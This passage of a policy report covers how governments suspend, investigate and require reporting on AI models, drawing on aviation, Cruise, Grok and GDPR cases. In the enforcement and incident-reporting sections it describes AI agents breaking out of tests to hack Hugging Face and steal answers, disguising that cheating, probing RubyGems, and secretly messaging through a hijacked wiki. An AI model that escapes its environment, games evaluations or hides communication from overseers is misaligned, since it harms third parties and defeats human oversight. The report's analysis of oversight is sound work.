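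The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured the effect of Italy's block on ChatGPT in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They compared the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days, then recovered. Searches for tools to get around blocks rose, as did use of Tor, which hides a user's location. The quick recovery could mean that programmers regained access to ChatGPT or that they managed without it.

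In a later version of the study behind the 50% figure, with more than 36,000 GitHub users, the same economists found mixed effects. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. So we can't assume that taking away a popular AI tool halves people's output, even for two days. Both versions cover 2023, when programmers asked ChatGPT for snippets of code. Companies that now hand whole projects to AI agents could lose far more.

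There was much better evidence for blocking Grok in January 2026, because anyone on X could see the sexualised images. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January and Malaysia the next day. Malaysia's regulator had already sent two notices to X and its AI company, and objected that their replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse. Unlike Italy, the two countries blocked the service themselves, through local internet providers. People could get around the Malaysian block with a virtual private network or by changing their settings, and Grok's account on X still replied to posts.

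A block that users can get around can still work if its purpose is to put pressure on a company. Days after the blocks began, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, and Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February. Regulators elsewhere were investigating at the same time, so it is hard to know how much the blocks contributed.

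California's order against Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, depended partly on whether officials could trust the company. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had at first shown it only the video up to the initial stop. Cruise disputed this.

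On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver, with immediate effect and no end date. It gave two main grounds: the cars were not safe for public use, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a person at the wheel. It soon announced a software fix for the dragging, but this did not address the misrepresentation, and a suspension can continue after a technical fault is fixed if the regulator no longer believes what the company tells it. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, and Cruise never got the driverless permits back.

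### Grounding the 737 MAX and the MD-11

Aviation regulators have far more practice at this. The FAA can issue a binding safety order, called an airworthiness directive, when it finds an unsafe condition that is "likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design". The FAA does not have to know the root cause first, and in an emergency it can issue the directive before taking comments from airlines and manufacturers.

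Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in under five months, killing everyone aboard. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 with 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 with 157. In both crashes, a reading from one faulty sensor caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing and the FAA had underestimated the danger of MCAS during certification.

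China was the first country to order its airlines to stop flying the aircraft, on 11 March, and Indonesia followed the same day. China's regulator had no proof that the crashes shared a cause, but acted because both aircraft were nearly new and had crashed soon after take-off. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union acted on 12 March, while the FAA still said it had "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". Canada acted on the morning of 13 March and the United States that afternoon, after refined satellite data and wreckage from the site showed that the two flights were similar.

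The FAA's decision after the first crash had much worse results than its conduct in those last two days, for which commentators often blame it. In November 2018 it told airlines to remind pilots how to respond if the nose pitched down, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. FAA officials judged that the warning to pilots would keep the risk acceptable for the few months Boeing needed. The Ethiopian crash came before the new software was ready.

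The US grounding lasted 20 months. To fly again, each aircraft needed new software that compared readings from two sensors and could not keep pushing the nose down. Airlines also had to separate some wiring, test the sensors, fly each aircraft without passengers first and train pilots in a simulator. European regulators took until January 2021 to finish their own review and added some requirements. China, the first country to ground the aircraft, was among the last to let it fly again, and its airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. A manufacturer that satisfies its home regulator may therefore still face years of negotiation elsewhere. Boeing estimated early in 2020 that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion.

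The FAA moved faster with the MD-11, an old three-engined jet now used for cargo. On 4 November 2025, the left engine and its mounting tore off a UPS MD-11 during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed 15 people, most of them on the ground. UPS and FedEx stopped flying their MD-11s on 7 November on Boeing's recommendation. The next day, the FAA grounded the model until airlines inspected the aircraft and made any repairs using a method it approved. A week later, it extended the order to the older DC-10, which has a similar engine mounting. UPS retired its MD-11s in January 2026, while FedEx planned to return its own to service.

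Acting quickly was easier this time because investigators could see what had failed, the grounding stranded no passengers, and MD-11s made up only about 9% of UPS's fleet and 4% of FedEx's. The FAA looked for the same weakness in other aircraft and grounded those too, including the DC-10. The comparison is awkward for the Commerce Department, which suspended Fable but left alone several models that could do the same things in Anthropic's tests.

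### When a suspension is worth its cost

Officials can roughly calculate how much a suspension would have to reduce the risk of an attack to justify its cost. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a suspension would cost the company and its users $900 million, and that officials fear an attack that would do $20 billion of damage. To justify the suspension, they must believe it would cut the probability of that attack by more than 4.5 percentage points ($900 million ÷ $20 billion).

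Say officials think the chance of the attack is 6% if the model stays available. If a suspension would reduce that to 1%, the 5-point cut is worth $1 billion, so the order is barely worthwhile. But attackers may be able to switch to another company's model. If that means the chance falls only to 4%, the 2-point cut is worth $400 million, less than half of what the suspension costs. This is why Anthropic's tests of rival models mattered so much.

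The length of the order matters too. If the $900 million consists of $50 million a day for 18 days, and a fix on the sixth day would remove the danger just as well, a suspension that ended then would cost $300 million and would need to reduce the risk by only 1.5 points to be worthwhile. Vague conditions for lifting a suspension can therefore prolong it until it costs more than it is worth.

Nobody can estimate the chance of a novel cyberattack to within a percentage point or two. The calculation also treats a company's lost revenue and a stranger's death as interchangeable once someone has put a price on both. It is still useful because officials have to state how much they think the order reduces the risk, separately from how frightening they find the model. But having an estimate is not enough. The FAA's analysts produced one for the 737 MAX, and the agency still accepted the risk.

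### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours because every user reached it through computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run the model. A government can order the developer to take the files down and tell hosting sites and cloud companies to remove their copies. That makes the model harder for new users to get, but it does not remove copies already on private machines.

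No one has a complete list of who holds those copies, and their owners don't have to install updates. Owners can also retrain a model to remove its refusals, so the kind of fix that brought Fable back would not be available. US export controls also generally do not cover published technology.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers are producing a growing number of these open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and "difficult to control once released". The last effective time to intervene is before release. Open-weight models also weaken stop orders against other models, because once an open-weight model can do the same dangerous task, suspending a closed one reduces the risk only by the extra help the closed one gives. One of the models that matched Fable in Anthropic's tests was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company known for publishing its weights.

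### Proposed powers to halt a model

California may be the first to write a power of this kind for AI. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order that led to recommendations published on 18 November. Under them, companies would have to develop protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and someone would have to verify that the protocols work. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It could also cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors.

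The verified protocols may matter as much as the power itself. Anthropic had to shut out Americans in June because it could not separate them from foreigners, and a company that had practised partial shutdowns might have managed a narrower one. California's reach would be wide for a state, since the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) counts 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies as based there. The recommendations also call for independent testing during training, so the state might learn of a danger while a model was still in the laboratory, where the July incidents began. These are still proposals, and legislators would have to define an emergency and decide how a company could contest an order.

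The UK committee wants the government to have the power to restrict or halt deployment, because nothing currently guarantees action when officials and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It considers irreversible release a separate gap that needs its own safeguards. That is sensible, since halting deployment would do little once a model's weights were public.

Anthropic has proposed a much tighter limit on the government's power to block models. In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. In June Anthropic's chief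 executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for a power to block models that outside assessors found to present "unacceptable risks", which sounds like a lower bar.

A court hearing would have fixed the worst feature of the June order, because Commerce would have had to show a judge its evidence. But the word "imminent" could rule out many reasonable orders. On 11 March 2019 China's regulator could not have shown that another 737 MAX was about to crash, only that two had crashed in similar ways. The test would not have covered Grok's images, since the harm was serious and continuing but not catastrophic. One compromise would let an agency impose a short suspension on weaker evidence, but require it to persuade a court within days to extend it.

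## Enforcing laws that already exist

The Commerce Department could suspend Fable within hours because it did not have to prove that Anthropic had broken a rule. An agency that wants to fine a company, or control its conduct for years, usually has to prove a violation and must give the company time to respond. However, the agency does not need new legislation. The main risks are that the old law does not fit the new product, and that the penalty comes too late or is too small to change anything.

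### The stages of a case

Most cases begin with a request for information. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacted X about Grok's images on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. It sent legally binding requests the week after that, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026). A company that ignores such a request, or gives inaccurate answers, can expect a fine. In September Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and a further £30,000 for failing to answer a request.

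Some regulators get companies to change their practices without going any further. EconoTimes reported that in November X stopped training AI on information its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to (2026, *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*). Britain's Information Commissioner said in October that ten AI developers had changed how they handle data (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). Such changes come quickly, but without a ruling that other companies have to follow.

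In a formal investigation, the authority gathers evidence and then usually sends the company its provisional findings. In a case about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, the European Commission took more than two and a half years to reach that point, from opening proceedings in April 2024 to publishing preliminary findings on 3 December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can now read the file and reply in writing. The Commission can issue a decision only after that, with a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

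Alternatively, the two sides settle, which in the United States often happens through a consent order. The company typically admits nothing but accepts duties that can last 20 years. Someone then has to check that it complies, and the agency can seek penalties if it does not. The power to seek these penalties matters most to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Once an order is in place, each violation can cost the company more than $50,000, which adds up quickly for a company with millions of users.

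A final decision may not end the dispute. The European Commission began investigating X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly because its blue check marks misled users. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposed changes, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is still asking an EU court to annul the 2025 decision, and that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X.

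### The AI cases under way

By early December 2026 none of the four main AI cases had produced a decision.

| Case | Became public | Stage reached | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Office: OpenAI and Anthropic, over the summer incidents | October 2026 | Information requests | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FTC: OpenAI and Anthropic | September 2026 | Demands for documents and testimony | Usually an order first, with fines for breaking it |
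| European Commission: X, over Grok | January 2026 | Formal investigation | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Ofcom: X, over Grok | January 2026 | Formal investigation, no provisional findings | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and seek fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says that companies whose models pose systemic risk, the AI Act's category for the most powerful models, had to answer extra questions.

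According to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the summer incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. The Commission's first requests to leading developers cover outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

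Whether the Act covers those incidents is disputed. It excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Read literally, that exempts the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face, and some lawyers take this view. But the Act also requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's *development*, a duty that would mean little if the Act covered nothing before release. The exclusion also does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, although that exception seems to be meant for planned trials, and OpenAI did not plan for its agents to attack another company.

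The exemption looks strongest for the prototype and weaker for any model already on sale in Europe. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission would not say at a September briefing which versions were available there. A spokesman said at the briefing that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Timing is another obstacle, because the break-ins happened before the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act in August. If the exemption applies, the AI Office may learn a lot from its requests but be unable to punish anyone for what it learns.

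The FTC enforces an older and broader law, which lets it act against practices that mislead consumers, or that cause them substantial harm which they cannot reasonably avoid and which no benefit outweighs. It has sent OpenAI and Anthropic 50-page demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It has sent such demands to people at other AI companies, which it has not named.

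The request for marketing material suggests one way the law could apply. An AI agent attacking a business like Hugging Face is very different from an advertisement misleading a shopper. It would be easier to show that a company had promised customers a level of safety that its own incident records contradicted. Such a case could lead to an order on security and testing. But a developer could avoid another deception claim by promising less, so the FTC would need to include duties about conduct as well as honesty in the order.

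Anthropic has told investors that it expects disproportionate government scrutiny. The company has some reason to worry about the inquiry's independence, because the FTC's chairman also helps lead the White House task force on AI, but the agency's questions may still be valid. The FTC could help answer the complaint by publishing its legal theory and treating similar incidents at other companies the same way.

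Grok should be an easier case, because nobody disputes that sexual images of children are illegal. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, estimates that users made at least 23,000 such images with Grok and spread them on X. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. X had produced three of these assessments, and none covered Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. If the Commission confirms that X failed to assess Grok, it can penalise X for that failure without proving who was responsible for each image.

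Even an urgent investigation can be slow. Nine months after opening its investigation into X, Ofcom was still gathering evidence. By then it had found that some accounts without age verification could see pornography on X, a problem it considered separate from the Grok reports. X fixed this at once. Ofcom then paused the child-protection part of the case, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

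The British law covers Grok on X, where users share images with one another, but Ofcom says it cannot investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service. The Information Commissioner has opened an investigation of X and xAI, the company behind Grok, under data protection law, which covers how a developer builds and runs a model. An official who finds a gap in one law should therefore check related laws before asking for a new one.

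### Facebook's two settlements

Data protection has a longer record of what happens after a settlement. In 2011 the FTC alleged that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly made it public or shared it. The resulting consent order, finalised in August 2012, included no fine. It required Facebook to stop misrepresenting its privacy controls, get clear consent before overriding users' settings, run a privacy programme and pay for an outside assessment every two years for 20 years.

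In 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, mostly through a quiz that their friends had taken. Facebook had known about the problem since 2015. Yet its assessor, the accounting firm PwC, concluded that the company's privacy controls had worked effectively in the two years to February 2017. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, which relied heavily on what the company told it.

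In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the 2012 order. The penalty was about 9% of the company's 2018 revenue and by far the largest privacy penalty in the world at that time. A new order also required a privacy committee of independent directors, a review of each new product, and regular certifications of compliance that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to sign personally. A false certification could expose him to criminal penalties.

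Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, objecting that it left Facebook's business of collecting data for advertising largely unchanged and released the company from other claims the FTC already knew about. The share price rose almost 2% on the day the figure leaked, though investors may simply have been relieved that the uncertainty was over. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company had broken the new order as well, which the company denied.

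The first order was still useful, because the FTC could not have demanded $5 billion without it. But the demand came only after seven years and a newspaper investigation, because the monitoring had missed the breach. An order against an AI developer would need an FTC-approved assessor that could search the company's logs itself, much as METR wanted to do at OpenAI.

### Fines under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. By January 2025 regulators had imposed about €5.9 billion in fines, including €3.5 billion in Ireland, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The largest was €1.2 billion, against Meta in May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. That was about 1% of Meta's revenue for the previous year, or about a quarter of the maximum.

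Ireland dominates because of a rule called the one-stop shop. When a company operates across the EU, the regulator in the country of its main European office leads the case, and many American technology firms chose Dublin. The lead regulator sends a draft decision to its counterparts. If they object and the regulators cannot agree, a board of all the national regulators settles the dispute. The rule spares a company from 27 separate investigations, but the Irish regulator has to handle most of the largest cases.

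On 25 May 2018, the campaign group noyb accused Google, Facebook and Instagram of forcing users to accept the processing of their data. France handled the Google complaint itself because it found that Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions, and it fined the company €50 million within eight months. The Facebook and Instagram complaints went to Ireland, which announced fines totalling €390 million in January 2023, more than four and a half years later.

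The slower cases produced larger fines, mainly because other regulators intervened. Ireland's draft had proposed fining Facebook at most €36 million and accepted the company's main legal argument. The board rejected that argument, and the final fine was €210 million. In the data transfer case, Ireland had not wanted to fine Meta at all.

A regulator outside a company's home country can act alone in an emergency, but only for up to three months. Norway, which also applies the GDPR, used this power to ban Meta's behavioural advertising in July 2023, then fined the company one million kroner (roughly $100,000) a day for not complying. Meta let the fines accumulate while it contested them. That autumn the European Data Protection Board extended the ban across Europe, and Meta let users choose between accepting the advertising and paying for a version without it. Access to the whole European market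 was worth more to Meta than the daily fine.

From April 2027, an EU law adopted in 2025 will set deadlines for cross-border cases, generally giving the lead regulator 12 to 15 months for its work. The AI Act avoids the home-country problem for general-purpose models by making the Commission responsible for them. This is probably an improvement, though the Commission also took two years to fine X, and a foreign government that wants to protect a company needs to pressure only one regulator.

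### What the GDPR changed

Fines are a poor measure of a law's effect, since most companies that change their behaviour never receive one. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites' use of outside technology firms, such as advertisers and analytics companies, before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. A week afterwards, sites were using 15% fewer of these firms for visitors from the EU.

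Most of the drop had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising firms, which regulators had examined most closely. This is decent evidence that companies respond to the prospect of enforcement and relax when it fades. The websites also tended to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17% at first, largely to the benefit of Google and Facebook.

*The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz, 2023) used data from a company that tracks visitors to online travel sites, and compared sites in countries under the GDPR with similar sites elsewhere. It found that the company could see 12.5% fewer consumers under the GDPR, because some people used their new right to refuse tracking. But *Before and after GDPR* (Konrad Kollnig and colleagues, 2021) compared nearly two million Android apps from before and after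 the law and found only limited change in tracking.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, gives the largest estimate of the law's economic cost. The paper follows 4.1 million apps on Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by half. Developers cannot tell in advance which apps will become popular, so fewer launches also mean fewer successes. The paper's economic model implies that app use and the benefit to consumers would eventually fall by about a third.

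The timing makes the GDPR a plausible cause, but the law applies to any developer with European users, so there was no clean comparison group of unaffected apps. Google also changed its store's rules and removed poor apps during those years. Many of the apps that left had few users. The estimate that consumers lose a third of the benefit depends on the model and is less certain than the counts of exits and launches.

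Still, the burden and the fines seem to have fallen on different companies. A small developer with no lawyers could withdraw its app to avoid the risk, while Meta could contest a case for years. Enforcing AI law could have the same result if every developer faces the same paperwork, so it makes sense to reserve the most demanding requests for the companies whose models could do the most damage.

### Boeing's broken agreement

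In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA by hiding information about MCAS, the automatic system involved in both 737 MAX crashes. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, the department would drop the charge after three years if Boeing met certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, of which $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, $500 million was for victims' families and only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty.

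Boeing also promised to build a programme to prevent and detect fraud. Prosecutors decided against appointing an independent monitor because they concluded that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not taken part, so Boeing reported on its own progress.

On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, the panel blew out of the 737 MAX 9 over Oregon. In May the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to implement the anti-fraud programme throughout the company. Boeing disagreed, but in July it agreed to plead guilty, pay a second penalty and accept a monitor for three years. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024, partly because it gave the court too little say over the monitor.

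The Justice Department changed course the next year and agreed not to prosecute. Boeing committed about $1.1 billion more, including $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for safety and compliance work. It would hire a compliance consultant instead of having a monitor, and would avoid a conviction. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025 because a judge has little power to make prosecutors continue, but he said the agreement failed to secure the accountability the public needed. Some of the families appealed.

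The second agreement secured more money for families and safety work, and prosecutors argued that a trial might have produced neither. But Boeing had broken its promises and still avoided both the conviction and the monitor it had accepted a year earlier. Other companies may conclude that they can break a first settlement and later negotiate better terms. A regulator should appoint a monitor at the start and specify in writing what will happen after a breach, because it may have less bargaining power later.

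### Signs that a penalty has become a business cost

The simplest check on a penalty is to compare it with what the company gained. To deter a company that thinks only about money, a penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of being caught. Boeing's $243.6 million penalty equalled what prosecutors calculated it had saved by avoiding simulator training for pilots. If Boeing had expected a 50% chance of being caught, a penalty of $487.2 million would only have made the fraud break even. Delay lowers the cost to the company further, because it can use the money in the meantime.

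Larger fines, however, do little about a danger that managers have convinced themselves is small. Boeing expected the grounding to cost it more than $18 billion, over 70 times the criminal penalty, so it already had a strong financial reason to avoid a crash.

A company's behaviour after a fine is better evidence of whether the fine worked than its size. The pornography provider that Ofcom fined in September introduced age checks, so even a modest penalty seems to have worked. It is a worse sign if the company pays promptly but leaves the product unchanged, or if the regulator brings a similar complaint a few years later. Going to court is not a bad sign in itself, as X has contested its €120 million fine while also offering changes that the Commission accepted.

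Staffing is also worth checking because it costs money every year. Vergnolle cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If X pays a fine over Grok and the team stays that small, the company has probably decided that fines are cheaper than safety staff. The equivalent check for OpenAI and Anthropic would be whether they isolate their test systems properly and let outsiders try to break out of them, even when this delays a model.

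## Requiring companies to report incidents to the government

An agency can enforce the law only against failures it knows about. Anyone on X could see what Grok was doing, but the Australian government learned of the Medicare breach from an email that OpenAI chose to send. A reporting law makes such notices compulsory. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, begin their framework with the policy goal, which is sensible because the goal affects the rest of the design. Police who may have to stop an attack need a short report within hours, whereas a regulator trying to learn why agents escape from tests can wait weeks for a thorough one.

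Once legislators have a goal, they must decide:

- what triggers a report, and whether near misses count;
- how soon the company must send it;
- which body receives it;
- what protection the reporter gets;
- what the recipient has to do with it.

### Triggers and deadlines

One of the two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act, Article 73, covers high-risk systems. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it finds that its system probably played a part, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach that harms people across several member states. The provider may send an incomplete report first. The national authority then has seven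 days to take appropriate measures.

Article 73 has little practical effect yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* points out that the delay applies only to Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But Chapter III also contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and until those apply, companies have hardly anything to report.

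The other duty, in Article 55, falls on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. They must tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets specific deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

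California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This does not count if the developer was running a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

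A catastrophe here means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system on the EU market | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | National market surveillance authority | Applies, but most high-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
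| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | In force since January 2026 |
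| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House statement, 9 October 2026 | "Incidents involving their models", with no definition | "Immediately" | Not specified | Names no penalty |

The White House statement is the broadest of the five and the hardest to enforce. The full text, quoted by Curi and colleagues, also requires companies to repair the damage, cooperate with federal and state police, and put safeguards in place, and it warns that the government will not tolerate "delayed notification". But it doesn't make clear whether a gym booking that went wrong would count as an incident, or which companies it covers. A source told Axios that in the administration's separate framework for testing models before release, the definition of a frontier model depended on developers knowing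 when they were making one.

None of these rules fits the deaths linked to chatbots well. A companion chatbot is not normally a high-risk system under the EU's Act, and one suicide does not meet California's definition. From July 2027, a separate California law will require companion chatbot operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports will not show how often that safeguard failed.

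### The Hugging Face break-in under each rule

Article 73 is the easiest to rule out, because an internal test is not a high-risk product on sale in Europe.

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 55 of the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the break-in. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the article probably doesn't cover it, because the Act exempts testing before release and the reporting duty applies to providers of models already on the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that later ones may not be. The harm must also be serious. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's list of qualifying harms, which includes "serious harm to property or the environment", and notes that many of its terms are vague or undefined. Stolen test answers don't obviously qualify. OpenAI reported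 the break-in to the AI Office anyway, so nobody had to decide whether Article 55 required it.

The American state laws are no clearer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, rule out the first three kinds of critical safety incident because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, which leaves only deception. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests probably doesn't apply. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's review in August found that the agents had worked hard to make their cheating look legitimate, which makes the case for deception much stronger.

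The developer would still have to conclude that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that a limited intrusion to cheat on a test was far less serious than an event causing mass casualties. A regulator could reply that the law was written precisely for agents that coordinate a real attack without instructions. Both positions are reasonable, and the company makes the first decision.

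Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, because officials need a report to find out whether an incident involved deception or raised the risk. They would have companies report anything unexpected that reveals a dangerous capability or a security failure, even if it caused no harm. An agency could revise the list of reportable events as it learned which ones mattered. Companies could send a short notice while still containing the problem and provide details later.

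Existing state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary of the incident. Arnold and Llerena would also have companies report how hard the test environment was to escape, how long they took to detect the breach, and whether they had seen anything similar before. The last detail would have been especially useful in July, because OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May.

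A wider reporting trigger will produce many trivial reports that somebody has to read. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, with companies allowed to combine and anonymise them. That is a fair compromise for behaviour seen inside a laboratory, but it would work poorly when an agent has entered someone else's computers, because the victim needs to know which passwords to change.

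### Reports that came late or never came

In September independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public library of software, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. A European Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI about the incident but had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

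That does not prove that OpenAI broke the law. If its account is right, there may have been no serious incident to report. But OpenAI was judging its own agents' conduct, and the AI Office could question its judgement only because outsiders had published their own assessments.

In another case from the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to exchange messages, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found this case too. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 7 September that OpenAI had sent an incident report. Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident, but Regnier's on-the-record statement is better evidence. TNW noted that he would not tell reporters when the report had arrived, so the public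 cannot judge whether OpenAI met the standard of "without undue delay".

A deadline could have shortened the delay in reporting the Medicare breach. OpenAI emailed the Australian government 84 days after its agent got into the site, although its security team had written up the incident by 12 August. A 15-day limit starting on that date would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before the email, and a 72-hour limit would have required one by 15 August. Neither would necessarily have shortened the 55 days before 12 August, because the limit starts when a company discovers an incident. To shorten that period, a law has to make companies monitor their agents and search old logs when a new kind of failure is discovered, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face incident.

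The government lost time as well, because OpenAI's message went to an inbox for public tip-offs. Any reporting law should therefore name a contact point staffed at all hours, which costs very little.

### How aviation collects near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly after a controller cleared them to approach. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

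The FAA set up a reporting scheme the following year, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports, with funding from the FAA. Anyone involved in a flight can use this scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to describe a safety problem, including their own mistake. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the person for details. They then remove names and other identifying information and return a dated slip as proof of filing.

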